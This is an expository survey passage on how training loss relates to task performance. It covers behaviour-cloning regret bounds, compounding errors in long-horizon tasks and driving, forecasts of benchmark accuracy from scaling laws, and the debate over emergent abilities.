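Ordinary behaviour cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compared the learner with the expert over whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Their measure is the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce a given trajectory, and the sum runs over all trajectories. It is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if their trajectories never coincide. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that

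regret ≤ 4R·D²

where R is the most reward that a whole attempt can earn. The number of steps does not appear.

Minimizing total log loss over the demonstrations selects the model that makes the demonstrated trajectories most probable, which drives D² down as the number of demonstrations grows. If the learner chooses among K candidate policies using m demonstrations, its regret is at most 8R·ln(2K/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, this bound is 1.5% of R, whether each demonstration has 50 steps or 5,000.

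The proof relies on the first disagreement between learner and expert. Up to that point they have taken the same actions, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is acting. If they never disagree, the learner loses nothing, and if they do, it loses at most R. The same reasoning gives a bound in terms of joint loss. The chance of never disagreeing is the average of exp(−joint loss) over problems, which is at least exp(−nl), so

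regret ≤ R·(1 − exp(−nl))

In the example with 20 and 50 steps, this ceiling rises from 33% of R to 45%, even though the loss per step fell. The actual regret may be far below the ceiling, for the same reasons that exp(−nl) is pessimistic.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance of making at least one error over H steps can be as high as Hε. If every step is worth one point, then R = H, and multiplying the two gives H²ε. Foster and colleagues showed that training with log loss can remove the factor of H that comes from the chance of error. The factor that comes from R remains when rewards build up step by step, so regret can still grow linearly with the length of the task.

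Their result depends on several assumptions:

- The set of policies the model can represent must include the expert's.
- That set must not become more complex as the task gets longer. Sharing parameters across steps, as transformers do, helps with this, but a longer task may still call for a more complicated policy.
- The expert must be deterministic for the strongest form of the bound. With a random expert, regret shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and when every step carries a reward the learner may need a number of demonstrations that grows as H². Human text is closer to this case, because a writer could continue most sentences in many ways.

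The first assumption is the most doubtful for a model of limited size. A small network trained on optimal tours, for example, probably cannot represent an exact solver for 50 cities. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi and Block (2025) found that when no available model matches the expert, the ratio of the trained model's error to the best available model's error can grow with sequence length under next-token prediction. A more robust version of the method keeps this growth roughly linear, and no objective of the next-token type can do better in the worst case. Other methods could in principle avoid the growth, but may need far more computation.

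Foster and colleagues also tested their theory by training neural networks to imitate experts. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They scaled rewards so that the expert's total did not grow with the task's length. In Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, regret barely changed as they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, regret fell slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more data.

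A third task, closing brackets in the correct order, gave a different result. With the number of demonstrations fixed, a small transformer's regret rose with the number of brackets it had to produce. A rough measure of complexity based on the expert's weights also rose. The longer task therefore probably needed a more complicated policy, which would violate the second assumption.

The loss could also help select a model. During one training run on Walker2d, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, the validation log loss closely tracked the reward. Training with squared error instead produced some versions of the model with about the same validation loss but quite different rewards.

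### A smooth loss with unstable rewards

The mismatch can be much larger. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes training a model to imitate an expert on Walker2d, a simulated walking task, from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The researchers made the task as easy as they could, with plenty of data, no randomness in the expert or the simulated physics, and a model able to represent the expert's policy. The loss on held-out demonstrations, which measured how far the predicted actions were from the expert's, fell smoothly, but the reward swung sharply throughout training, sometimes from one weight update to the next.

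To find the cause, they slightly shifted the weights of a version of the model that walked well, in two directions that training might have taken. The loss changed almost linearly, but the reward rose and fell sharply, so tiny differences in the weights determined whether the figure kept walking.

Walking is unstable, so it amplifies such differences. If every step enlarges a deviation by 1%, it will be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. Block and colleagues proved that in some systems a policy's lost reward can grow exponentially with the number of steps while its cloning loss stays small. They also analysed a simpler case where the reward drops abruptly once a parameter is slightly too far from its best value. The loss changes smoothly across that point, so it can't be used to detect the drop.

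Across 278 variations of the experiment, larger networks and standard regularization did not stop the swings. Using new demonstrations at every update did not stop them either, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Lower learning rates and larger batches helped by reducing the random variation between updates, but they made training slower or require more computation. The best remedy was to use a running average of the weights as the model, which reduced the swings in every set-up the researchers tried. Similar swings occurred in other simulated bodies, though they were milder in some.

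The bound for whole trajectories is of little use when actions are continuous. A deterministic learner then almost never matches the expert's action exactly, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the trajectory is close to 1, and the bound does not rule out losing all the reward. Performance depends on whether small disagreements stay small, which the cloning loss does not measure.

Block and colleagues ran a smaller test on language models with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Neighbouring versions of a model sometimes continued the same opening with quite different plots, even when they always chose the most probable next token. This shows that small changes can spread through generated text, but not that they make it worse. The researchers measured how much the texts disagreed and did not settle on a measure of quality.

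### How many steps a language model can carry out

A task with one right answer at every step makes the cost of an error clearer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with the case where a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then

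H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives a length of about 7 steps when p is 90%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. The second improvement in accuracy is a tenth the size of the first, but each multiplies the length by about ten. If the model draws its steps at random, its loss per step, l, is −ln p, and the formula becomes exp(−nl) = s. Doubling the length at the same success rate therefore requires halving the loss.

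Sinha and colleagues then measured how far real models depart from this. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The models, from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

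All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of having made a mistake. A constant accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn would produce this result, but its accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Larger models lasted many more turns, although testing only the first turn would have shown little difference between most of them.

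The researchers next replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, so part of the decline came from the length of the text. It fell further as the proportion of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they too did worse when those answers contained errors. Measuring accuracy only after correct answers, as under teacher forcing, would not have shown the effect of earlier errors.

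Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. The models also no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent.

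In a final test, models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single turn. Each model's score was the largest number of words for which it was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested managed more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters. Among reasoning models available in 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's score would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.990% per word and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.948%. A benchmark of single additions would need many thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

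This experiment measured accuracy rather than loss, and scoring answers as right or wrong can hide gradual progress. It also excluded most of the complications that make exp(−nl) unreliable, because there was one correct plan, every error mattered, and the whole-task score gave no credit for correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues still found that earlier errors led to more errors in more realistic tasks, including web shopping, but the steps in such tasks vary in difficulty and some mistakes are easy to undo.

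### When loss and driving improved together

In driving, each action changes what the car faces next, and a small error can end in a collision. These are among the features that, in theory, can make loss a poor guide to performance. Even so, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that lower loss went with better driving. The team, at the self-driving car developer Waymo, trained 84 transformers with 900,000 to 118 million parameters on data from 447,000 hours of human driving.

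Each model took five seconds of traffic as input and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds, as a sequence of small movements. Training used teacher forcing and cross-entropy, as in a language model. The lowest loss for a given amount of compute followed a power law plus a constant, and the distance between the predicted and actual paths also fell as compute increased.

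Those distances are open-loop measures, since the predictions had no effect on the traffic. For a closed-loop test, the researchers briefly fine-tuned models of different sizes to plan one car's movements along a given route, then had them control the car in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as pretraining compute increased, along a curve similar to the loss curve.

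Several features of the experiment probably helped. The task stayed the same length for every model, so a lower loss per movement also meant a lower joint loss. The models shared an architecture and a training objective, whereas earlier studies that found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results had compared quite different systems. The planner also made a new plan every tenth of a second, so it had many chances to correct earlier errors. Each time, it sampled 128 possible paths and chose one close to the others, with some preference for progress, so one bad sample was unlikely to decide the outcome.

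Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of compute, a little over two orders of magnitude, is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance. The failure count also tends to be lower for planners that drive like humans, and human driving is close to what the models were trained to predict. The researchers adjusted each planner's preference for progress to make the planners equally assertive, not to minimize failures, but they apparently did so on the same scenarios they used for the final score. A separate set would have been a better test.

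*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found steady gains from scale. It trained behaviour-cloning models on increasing numbers of recorded scenes, with three random starting points, and tested them in closed-loop simulation on new scenes. With more training scenes, collisions and departures from the road became less frequent, following a curved power law that flattened at about 20,000 scenes.

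Neither study tested whether the relation between loss and failures stays the same on longer drives. If a planner failed in 1% of 30-second scenarios, and the failures were independent, it would have a 30% chance of driving for an hour without failing.

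## Predicting benchmark accuracy from pretraining loss

Small and large language models answer the same questions on a benchmark, so the problem size stays fixed, as it did in Waymo's driving experiments. If developers also keep the training recipe the same, they can measure how accuracy changes with loss in small models and extrapolate to a large one. Forecasters disagree about which loss to use, and some have found that they predict accuracy better without using loss.

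### From loss to average error

For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three web text datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is compute-optimal because a small model is cheaper to run, and the researchers wanted a scaling law that covered this practice.

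They began with the Chinchilla formula, assumed that its two exponents were equal, and rewrote it in terms of compute C and the token-to-parameter ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η)

Changing the ratio M shifts the curve up or down but does not change its exponent. Runs at different ratios therefore form parallel lines on log-log axes once E is subtracted from the loss. The measured losses fit this pattern except at the lowest ratio, 5 tokens per parameter.

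The second formula links the loss on held-out web text to the error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model whose loss is so high that the exponential term is effectively zero. The constant k sets how far the error can fall below ε, and γ sets how sharply the error responds to the loss. Since the loss cannot go below its floor E, the error cannot go below ε − k·exp(−γE).

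With invented values of ε = 80%, k = 2.4 and γ = 0.8, a loss of 3.0 gives an error of 58%. Reducing the loss to 2.5 lowers the error to 48%, and reducing it to 2.0 lowers the error to 32%. The second reduction of half a nat lowers the error more than the first, although it also takes much more compute. If the loss can't fall below 1.8, the error can't fall below 23%.

When ε = k = 1 and γ = n, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−nL), the chance of failing to reproduce an n-step answer exactly. Gadre and colleagues instead fitted all three constants, so one formula could cover an average of tests that work quite differently.

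They fitted the loss formula to five small runs, and the error formula to those five plus a 1.4-billion-parameter run. They then combined the two formulas to forecast the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute to train as all six runs together. The forecast was off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the true error rate, depending on the training text. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the forecast was off by 3.6%.

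The 0.05% error is probably partly luck. The curve has three constants and was fitted to only six points, and without the 1.4-billion-parameter run the same forecast was off by 10.64%. Forecasting the loss alone took about a tenth of the compute.

### Why an average is easier to predict

Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, forecasts at 6.9 billion parameters were off by 26% to 82% of the true error rate. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast is off by 24 percentage points.

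Averaging across tasks lets errors in opposite directions cancel. If each of 17 task forecasts is off by about 5 points, independently of the others, the forecast of the tasks' average accuracy is typically off by 5/√17, or about 1.2 points. Errors with a common cause, such as a bad loss forecast, do not cancel this way.

Averaging across tasks also smooths the curve. One task may improve mostly as the loss falls from 3.2 to 2.9, and another as it falls from 2.7 to 2.4. The average over enough such tasks rises gradually, so a formula with three constants can fit it.

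The choice of tasks also made accuracy easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tests and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This excluded MMLU, a large set of exam questions on which their models did little better than guess. They report that adding such tests back does not overturn the result, but this is weak reassurance, because a test on which every model guesses only adds a constant to the average. Such a test makes the average harder to predict once a larger model learns to answer it.

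A forecast of average benchmark accuracy can help a developer choose between training recipes, but it is of little use for predicting whether the next model will be able to solve a particular kind of problem.

### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, set out to forecast single tasks. They replaced the loss on general text with a task loss, the bits per byte a model needs for the correct answer when given the question. Their two-step prediction first forecasts this loss with the Chinchilla formula, fitted separately for each task. It then converts the loss into accuracy through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Written so that all the constants are positive, it is

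accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

Accuracy stays near b, roughly the score from guessing, when loss is high, and levels off at a + b when loss is low. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets its steepness.

The "ladder" consists of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They fitted the first formula to the final losses of these 16 runs. They fitted the second to about 1,400 checkpoints, versions of the models saved during training, because the relationship between loss and accuracy was much the same whether or not a run had finished.

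An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the ladder gives

L = 0.40 + 60/N^0.25 + 600/D^0.3

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70/(1 + exp(10(L − 0.70)))

The largest ladder model, with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 256 billion tokens, has a task loss of 0.40 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.95 and an accuracy of 30%. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the forecast loss is 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.71, which gives an accuracy of 58%.

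Now suppose that the large model's true loss is 0.67. The loss forecast was then only 6% too high, but the sigmoid gives an accuracy of 65% at the true loss, so the accuracy forecast was 7 points too low. The curve's slope at its midpoint is ak/4, which here means 1.75 points of accuracy for every 0.01 of loss. On the flat part, the same 0.04 error in loss, such as forecasting 0.35 when the true loss is 0.31, would make the accuracy forecast only 0.7 points too low.

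The second step can also add error. All the ladder models sit on the lower bend of the curve, so they provide little evidence of how steep the middle is. If the true k is 12 rather than 10, the large model scores 66%, and the total error grows to 8 points.

### How the ladder forecasts turned out

Bhagia and colleagues tested their method on two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used 1% of the compute for these two. The table gives forecast and actual accuracy in percent.

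| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

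The forecasts came within about 2 points on the first four tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, and they were far too low on the two ARC sets of school science questions. Both forecasting the loss and converting it to accuracy with the sigmoid contributed to the error. For the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, the forecast loss was 7.0% too high, and the sigmoid would have put the accuracy 7.6% too low even with the true loss. Together, the two steps gave an accuracy 16.9% too low.

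The forecast for Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, looks successful partly because its errors cancelled. The forecast loss was 4.3% too high, which should have made the accuracy forecast too low, but the sigmoid erred by 4.7% in the other direction. The MMLU forecast is more convincing because both steps were accurate, with errors of 1.3% for the loss and 0.3% for the accuracy.

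Tasks whose loss varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints tended to have worse forecasts, so a developer can use the ladder to get some warning of a poor forecast. Cutting the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7B model's raised the error of the MMLU forecast from 1.3% to about 12%. For a given amount of compute, adding larger models to the ladder improved forecasts more than training the small ones for longer.

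All these scores come from ranked classification, which takes the option with the lowest bits per byte as the model's answer. In the more familiar format, the model reads all the options and answers with a letter. Models can do this only at several billion parameters, so a ladder of smaller models provides no trend to extrapolate.

### Which loss to use

In the ladder experiment, the loss on general web text predicted task accuracy better on average than the loss on the tasks' own answers. Across all eight tasks, the general loss gave an average error of 3.0% for the 7B model and 5.4% for the 13B, compared with 5.9% and 6.1% for the task loss. On ARC-Challenge, using the general loss cut the 7B model's relative error from 16.9% to 1.4%. The task loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and Bhagia and colleagues chose it for that reason.

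Prediction error on MMLU rose to 18.3% when the researchers used a loss that also covers the wrong options, even though such a loss should track accuracy even more closely, since accuracy depends on how the options compare. The Chinchilla formula fit this loss less well, which made the first step's errors larger, and accuracy was more sensitive to it, so the second step magnified those errors.

Loss on general text can also be a poor predictor of benchmark accuracy. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared how different settings ranked by loss and by average benchmark score. The rankings agreed 42% of the time when loss was measured on held-out training documents, and 93% when it was measured on a selected set of benchmark data, web pages and code. The developers chose the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks, so some of the 93% agreement results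 from that selection.

Any single average also discards information about which tokens the model predicts poorly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on public records of earlier training runs, using the losses on individual tokens as input. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean absolute error of 2.04%, 38% lower than that of the usual logistic curves based on average loss.

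### Leaving out the loss

If the error in a loss forecast grows on its way through the sigmoid, one remedy is to fit accuracy to compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, proposed the law

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing:

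Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

The researchers rescaled accuracy so that a model that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They estimated the chance score from ten very small models rather than from the number of answer options. Their scaling law for accuracy has no floor term, unlike a law for loss, because they assumed that a model with unlimited compute could answer every question. Some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers, so they also give a version of the law in which the maximum accuracy is below 100%.

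The two constants are enough to produce an S-shaped curve. If a model scores 40% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and α is 0.2, then Q is 0.20 and −log Q is 1.61. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.40, to 0.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 65%. Another hundredfold increase raises accuracy to 83%. With a hundredth of the original compute, the model would score 26%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

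Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. To test the law, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that the model must solve in writing.

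They then fitted two-step laws to the same runs. The direct law had an average relative error of 1.96%, compared with 6.67% for a two-step law with a straight line from loss to accuracy and 6.35% for one with a sigmoid. The researchers attribute the difference to errors that compound between the steps. The comparison appears to cover only five multiple-choice tests (the two ARC sets, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), because the direct law's average error is exactly 1.96% over those five but 4.72% over all 12 benchmarks. Task loss is easiest to define for multiple-choice tests, so this selection did not put the two-step method at a disadvantage in that respect.

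Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a single-step formula, and it did worse than their two-step method on four of eight tasks. The two findings don't clearly conflict, because the tests differed. Bhagia and colleagues fit their single-step formula's seven constants to 16 final scores, then forecast runs with about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues fit two constants using dozens of training budgets and extrapolated by at most a factor of 6.7 in compute. The direct law looks like the better choice when there are many runs close to the target. It is still unclear which method is better for a long extrapolation from a few small runs.

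The two-constant law also depends on keeping the token-to-parameter ratio fixed, at 20 in the main experiments. Compute alone cannot distinguish a large model trained briefly from a small one trained for a long time, and these can differ in accuracy. To cover other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues used

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

If D = rN with r constant, then N = √(C/(6r)) and D = √(rC/6), so both terms become powers of C. Their sum is close to a single power law when α and β are similar, so the simpler law can work at a fixed ratio. Changing r changes the weight of each term, and the simpler law's constant A no longer applies. On a test set of larger runs and runs with 160 tokens per parameter, the extended law's predictions were off by an average of 1.8 points.

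### Tasks that small models cannot do

None of these curves can be fitted from models that score zero. In the Delphi models, accuracy on GSM8K stays at the noise level until training reaches about 10^22 operations, so runs that use less compute show no trend.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving models measured amounts of help on the test. They showed the model either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with a proportion of the words hidden. With half the words visible, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit one sigmoid to both variables and use it to forecast how a large model would score with no help.

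A hinted scaling law fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. It used the most demanding kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token. An ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three hard benchmarks.

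The method needs worked solutions, and it assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to the same increase in scale for small and large models. The data supported this assumption better for some combinations of models and hints than for others. Still, the method extends forecasting to tasks that no small model can yet do, which are the ones developers most want to forecast.

### Forecasting the whole training run

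The laws described so far predict the loss at the end of a training run. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits formulas to the whole course of training, for language models and for models that also handle images. The formulas cover the loss, evaluation metrics and the overall magnitude of the model's weights. They combine end-point scaling laws with convex optimization theory and a way of rescaling training curves known as collapse.

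*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* describes the basic form of collapse. When researchers rescale compute and loss so that both equal 1 at the end of training, the loss curves of models of different sizes fall on top of one another. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) writes the rescaled loss as

F(x) = (L(xT) − E)/(L(T) − E)

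where T is the length of the run and x is the fraction completed.

Suppose a small model has a loss of 2.84 halfway through training and 2.60 at the end, and the floor is 1.80. Its excess loss at the halfway point is 1.04, or 1.3 times the final 0.80. If an end-point law predicts that a larger model will finish at 2.20, its loss halfway should be 1.80 + 1.3 × 0.40, or 2.32. If the developers measured 2.40 instead, they would know that either the run or the forecast had gone wrong, and could still act on it.

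Training-loss curves from models of different sizes coincide only if the runs have the same number of tokens per parameter and the developers adjust settings such as the learning rate correctly for each size. *Scaling with Collapse* found that curves for families of language models coincided precisely when those settings were optimal for the amount of data, and it used departures from the common curve as an early sign of training problems.

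Convex optimization theory describes how loss falls during training for convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks do not satisfy its assumptions, but *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) found that they often behave as if they did, with the gap between the loss and its limit shrinking in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. When a model overfitted severely, the approach still predicted training loss but not test loss.

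Bu and colleagues' approach is attractive for benchmark forecasts because a formula for the whole run can be fitted to every checkpoint. The ladder used its 1,400 checkpoints only to help fit its second step, and fitted the first to 16 final losses. However, checkpoints from one run are not independent, so 1,400 of them carry much less information than 1,400 separate runs. Errors in the end-point law also carry over to the whole-run law that contains it. In the example, a wrong forecast of the final loss of 2.20 would make the halfway figure wrong as well.

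### What the successful forecasts have in common

When loss is used to predict accuracy across models, the most important thing for the models to share is their training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same corpus had similar abilities whenever they had the same loss, even with randomized architectures. Each task had its own curve relating loss to ability, and these curves differed greatly and did not always rise steadily. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports something similar for models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. On every task, runs that repeated their training text fell on the same steady curve as runs that added paraphrases of it.

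The constants of such a curve depend on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on ordinary web text alone. With newly estimated constants, their formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but the models' scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

The forecasts also used tasks on which small models already showed some progress. Gadre and colleagues required accuracy 10 points above chance, and Bhagia and colleagues dropped two tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because accuracy did not rise steadily along the ladder. These precautions are sensible because fitting a curve requires a trend, but they mean that the published errors come from tasks selected partly for being predictable. Hinting also requires some progress from small models, since the hints must raise their accuracy above zero.

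Most of the predictions were for base models, which have only been pretrained. Gadre et al. and Krajewski et al. both note that their laws do not cover later training, although it shapes nearly every model people use.

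## Why loss and accuracy can move differently

Loss and accuracy are both calculated from the same probabilities. Loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct text, averaged over many tokens. Accuracy depends on which answer the model ranks highest, and each question counts as either right or wrong. A model can therefore improve on one measure while staying the same or getting worse on the other.

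### Wrong answers compete with the right one

A model gets a multiple-choice question wrong whenever it gives any wrong option a higher probability than the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The remaining 0.30 goes to text outside the options. A larger model gives the right answer 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92 nats, but only the small model answers correctly.

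In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation from loss to score to see where the trend with scale weakens. For a single question, they converted the log-likelihood of the right answer to a probability, then divided it by the total probability of the listed options to get the right answer's share. They scored the shares in two ways. Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the shares and the ideal result (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

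In the example, the right answer's probability rises by a third, but its share of the total probability across the answer options falls from 43% to 42% because that total rises by more than a third. The Brier score worsens from 0.48 to 0.57.

The researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability left rank correlations unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the answer options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score had little further effect, but switching to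 accuracy weakened the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, probably because the model learns what kind of answer fits a question before it learns which one is correct. But even among questions whose right answers had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude.

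Even when averaged over many questions, the same loss can occur with very different accuracy. Suppose a model takes two multiple-choice tests with four options per question and always assigns probability 0.40 to the right answer. Its average loss on the right answers is then 0.92 on both tests. On the first test, it assigns 0.20 to each wrong answer and scores 100%. On the second, it always assigns 0.50 to one wrong answer and 0.05 to each of the other two, so it scores zero.

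This is compatible with the successful benchmark forecasts of Gadre, Bhagia and their colleagues. If the share of questions with a strong wrong option changes steadily as models grow, average accuracy can still follow a smooth curve. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked at single questions, where the trend is noisiest. Their result does explain why a curve from loss to accuracy is specific to a benchmark, because rewriting only the wrong options could change the accuracy without changing the loss on the right answers.

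They suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but it is unclear whether anyone could extrapolate such trends reliably. Using a single average loss over all the options made Bhagia and colleagues' MMLU forecast much worse, and such an average cannot show whether the probability on a given question went mostly to one wrong option or was spread across several.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the dispute over emergence

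In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it. On short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

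Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how such a curve can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later 540-billion-parameter model with a similar design, scored above chance after training with about five times as much compute as the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models.

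In reply, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Their main example is an answer several tokens long that earns credit only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance of getting each token right raised to the power of the number of tokens, the same arithmetic as exp(−nl). The table shows this for a five-digit answer.

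| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the proportion of fully correct answers stays low and then climbs quickly. A small test makes the climb look even more sudden. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time would answer about three questions in 10,000 correctly, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

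Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest model's exact accuracy was above chance.

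For models whose outputs were unavailable, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those metrics, because widely used metrics would account for many of the claimed abilities even if they did not cause them. A more direct test used the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. Several of their jumps in performance on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score.

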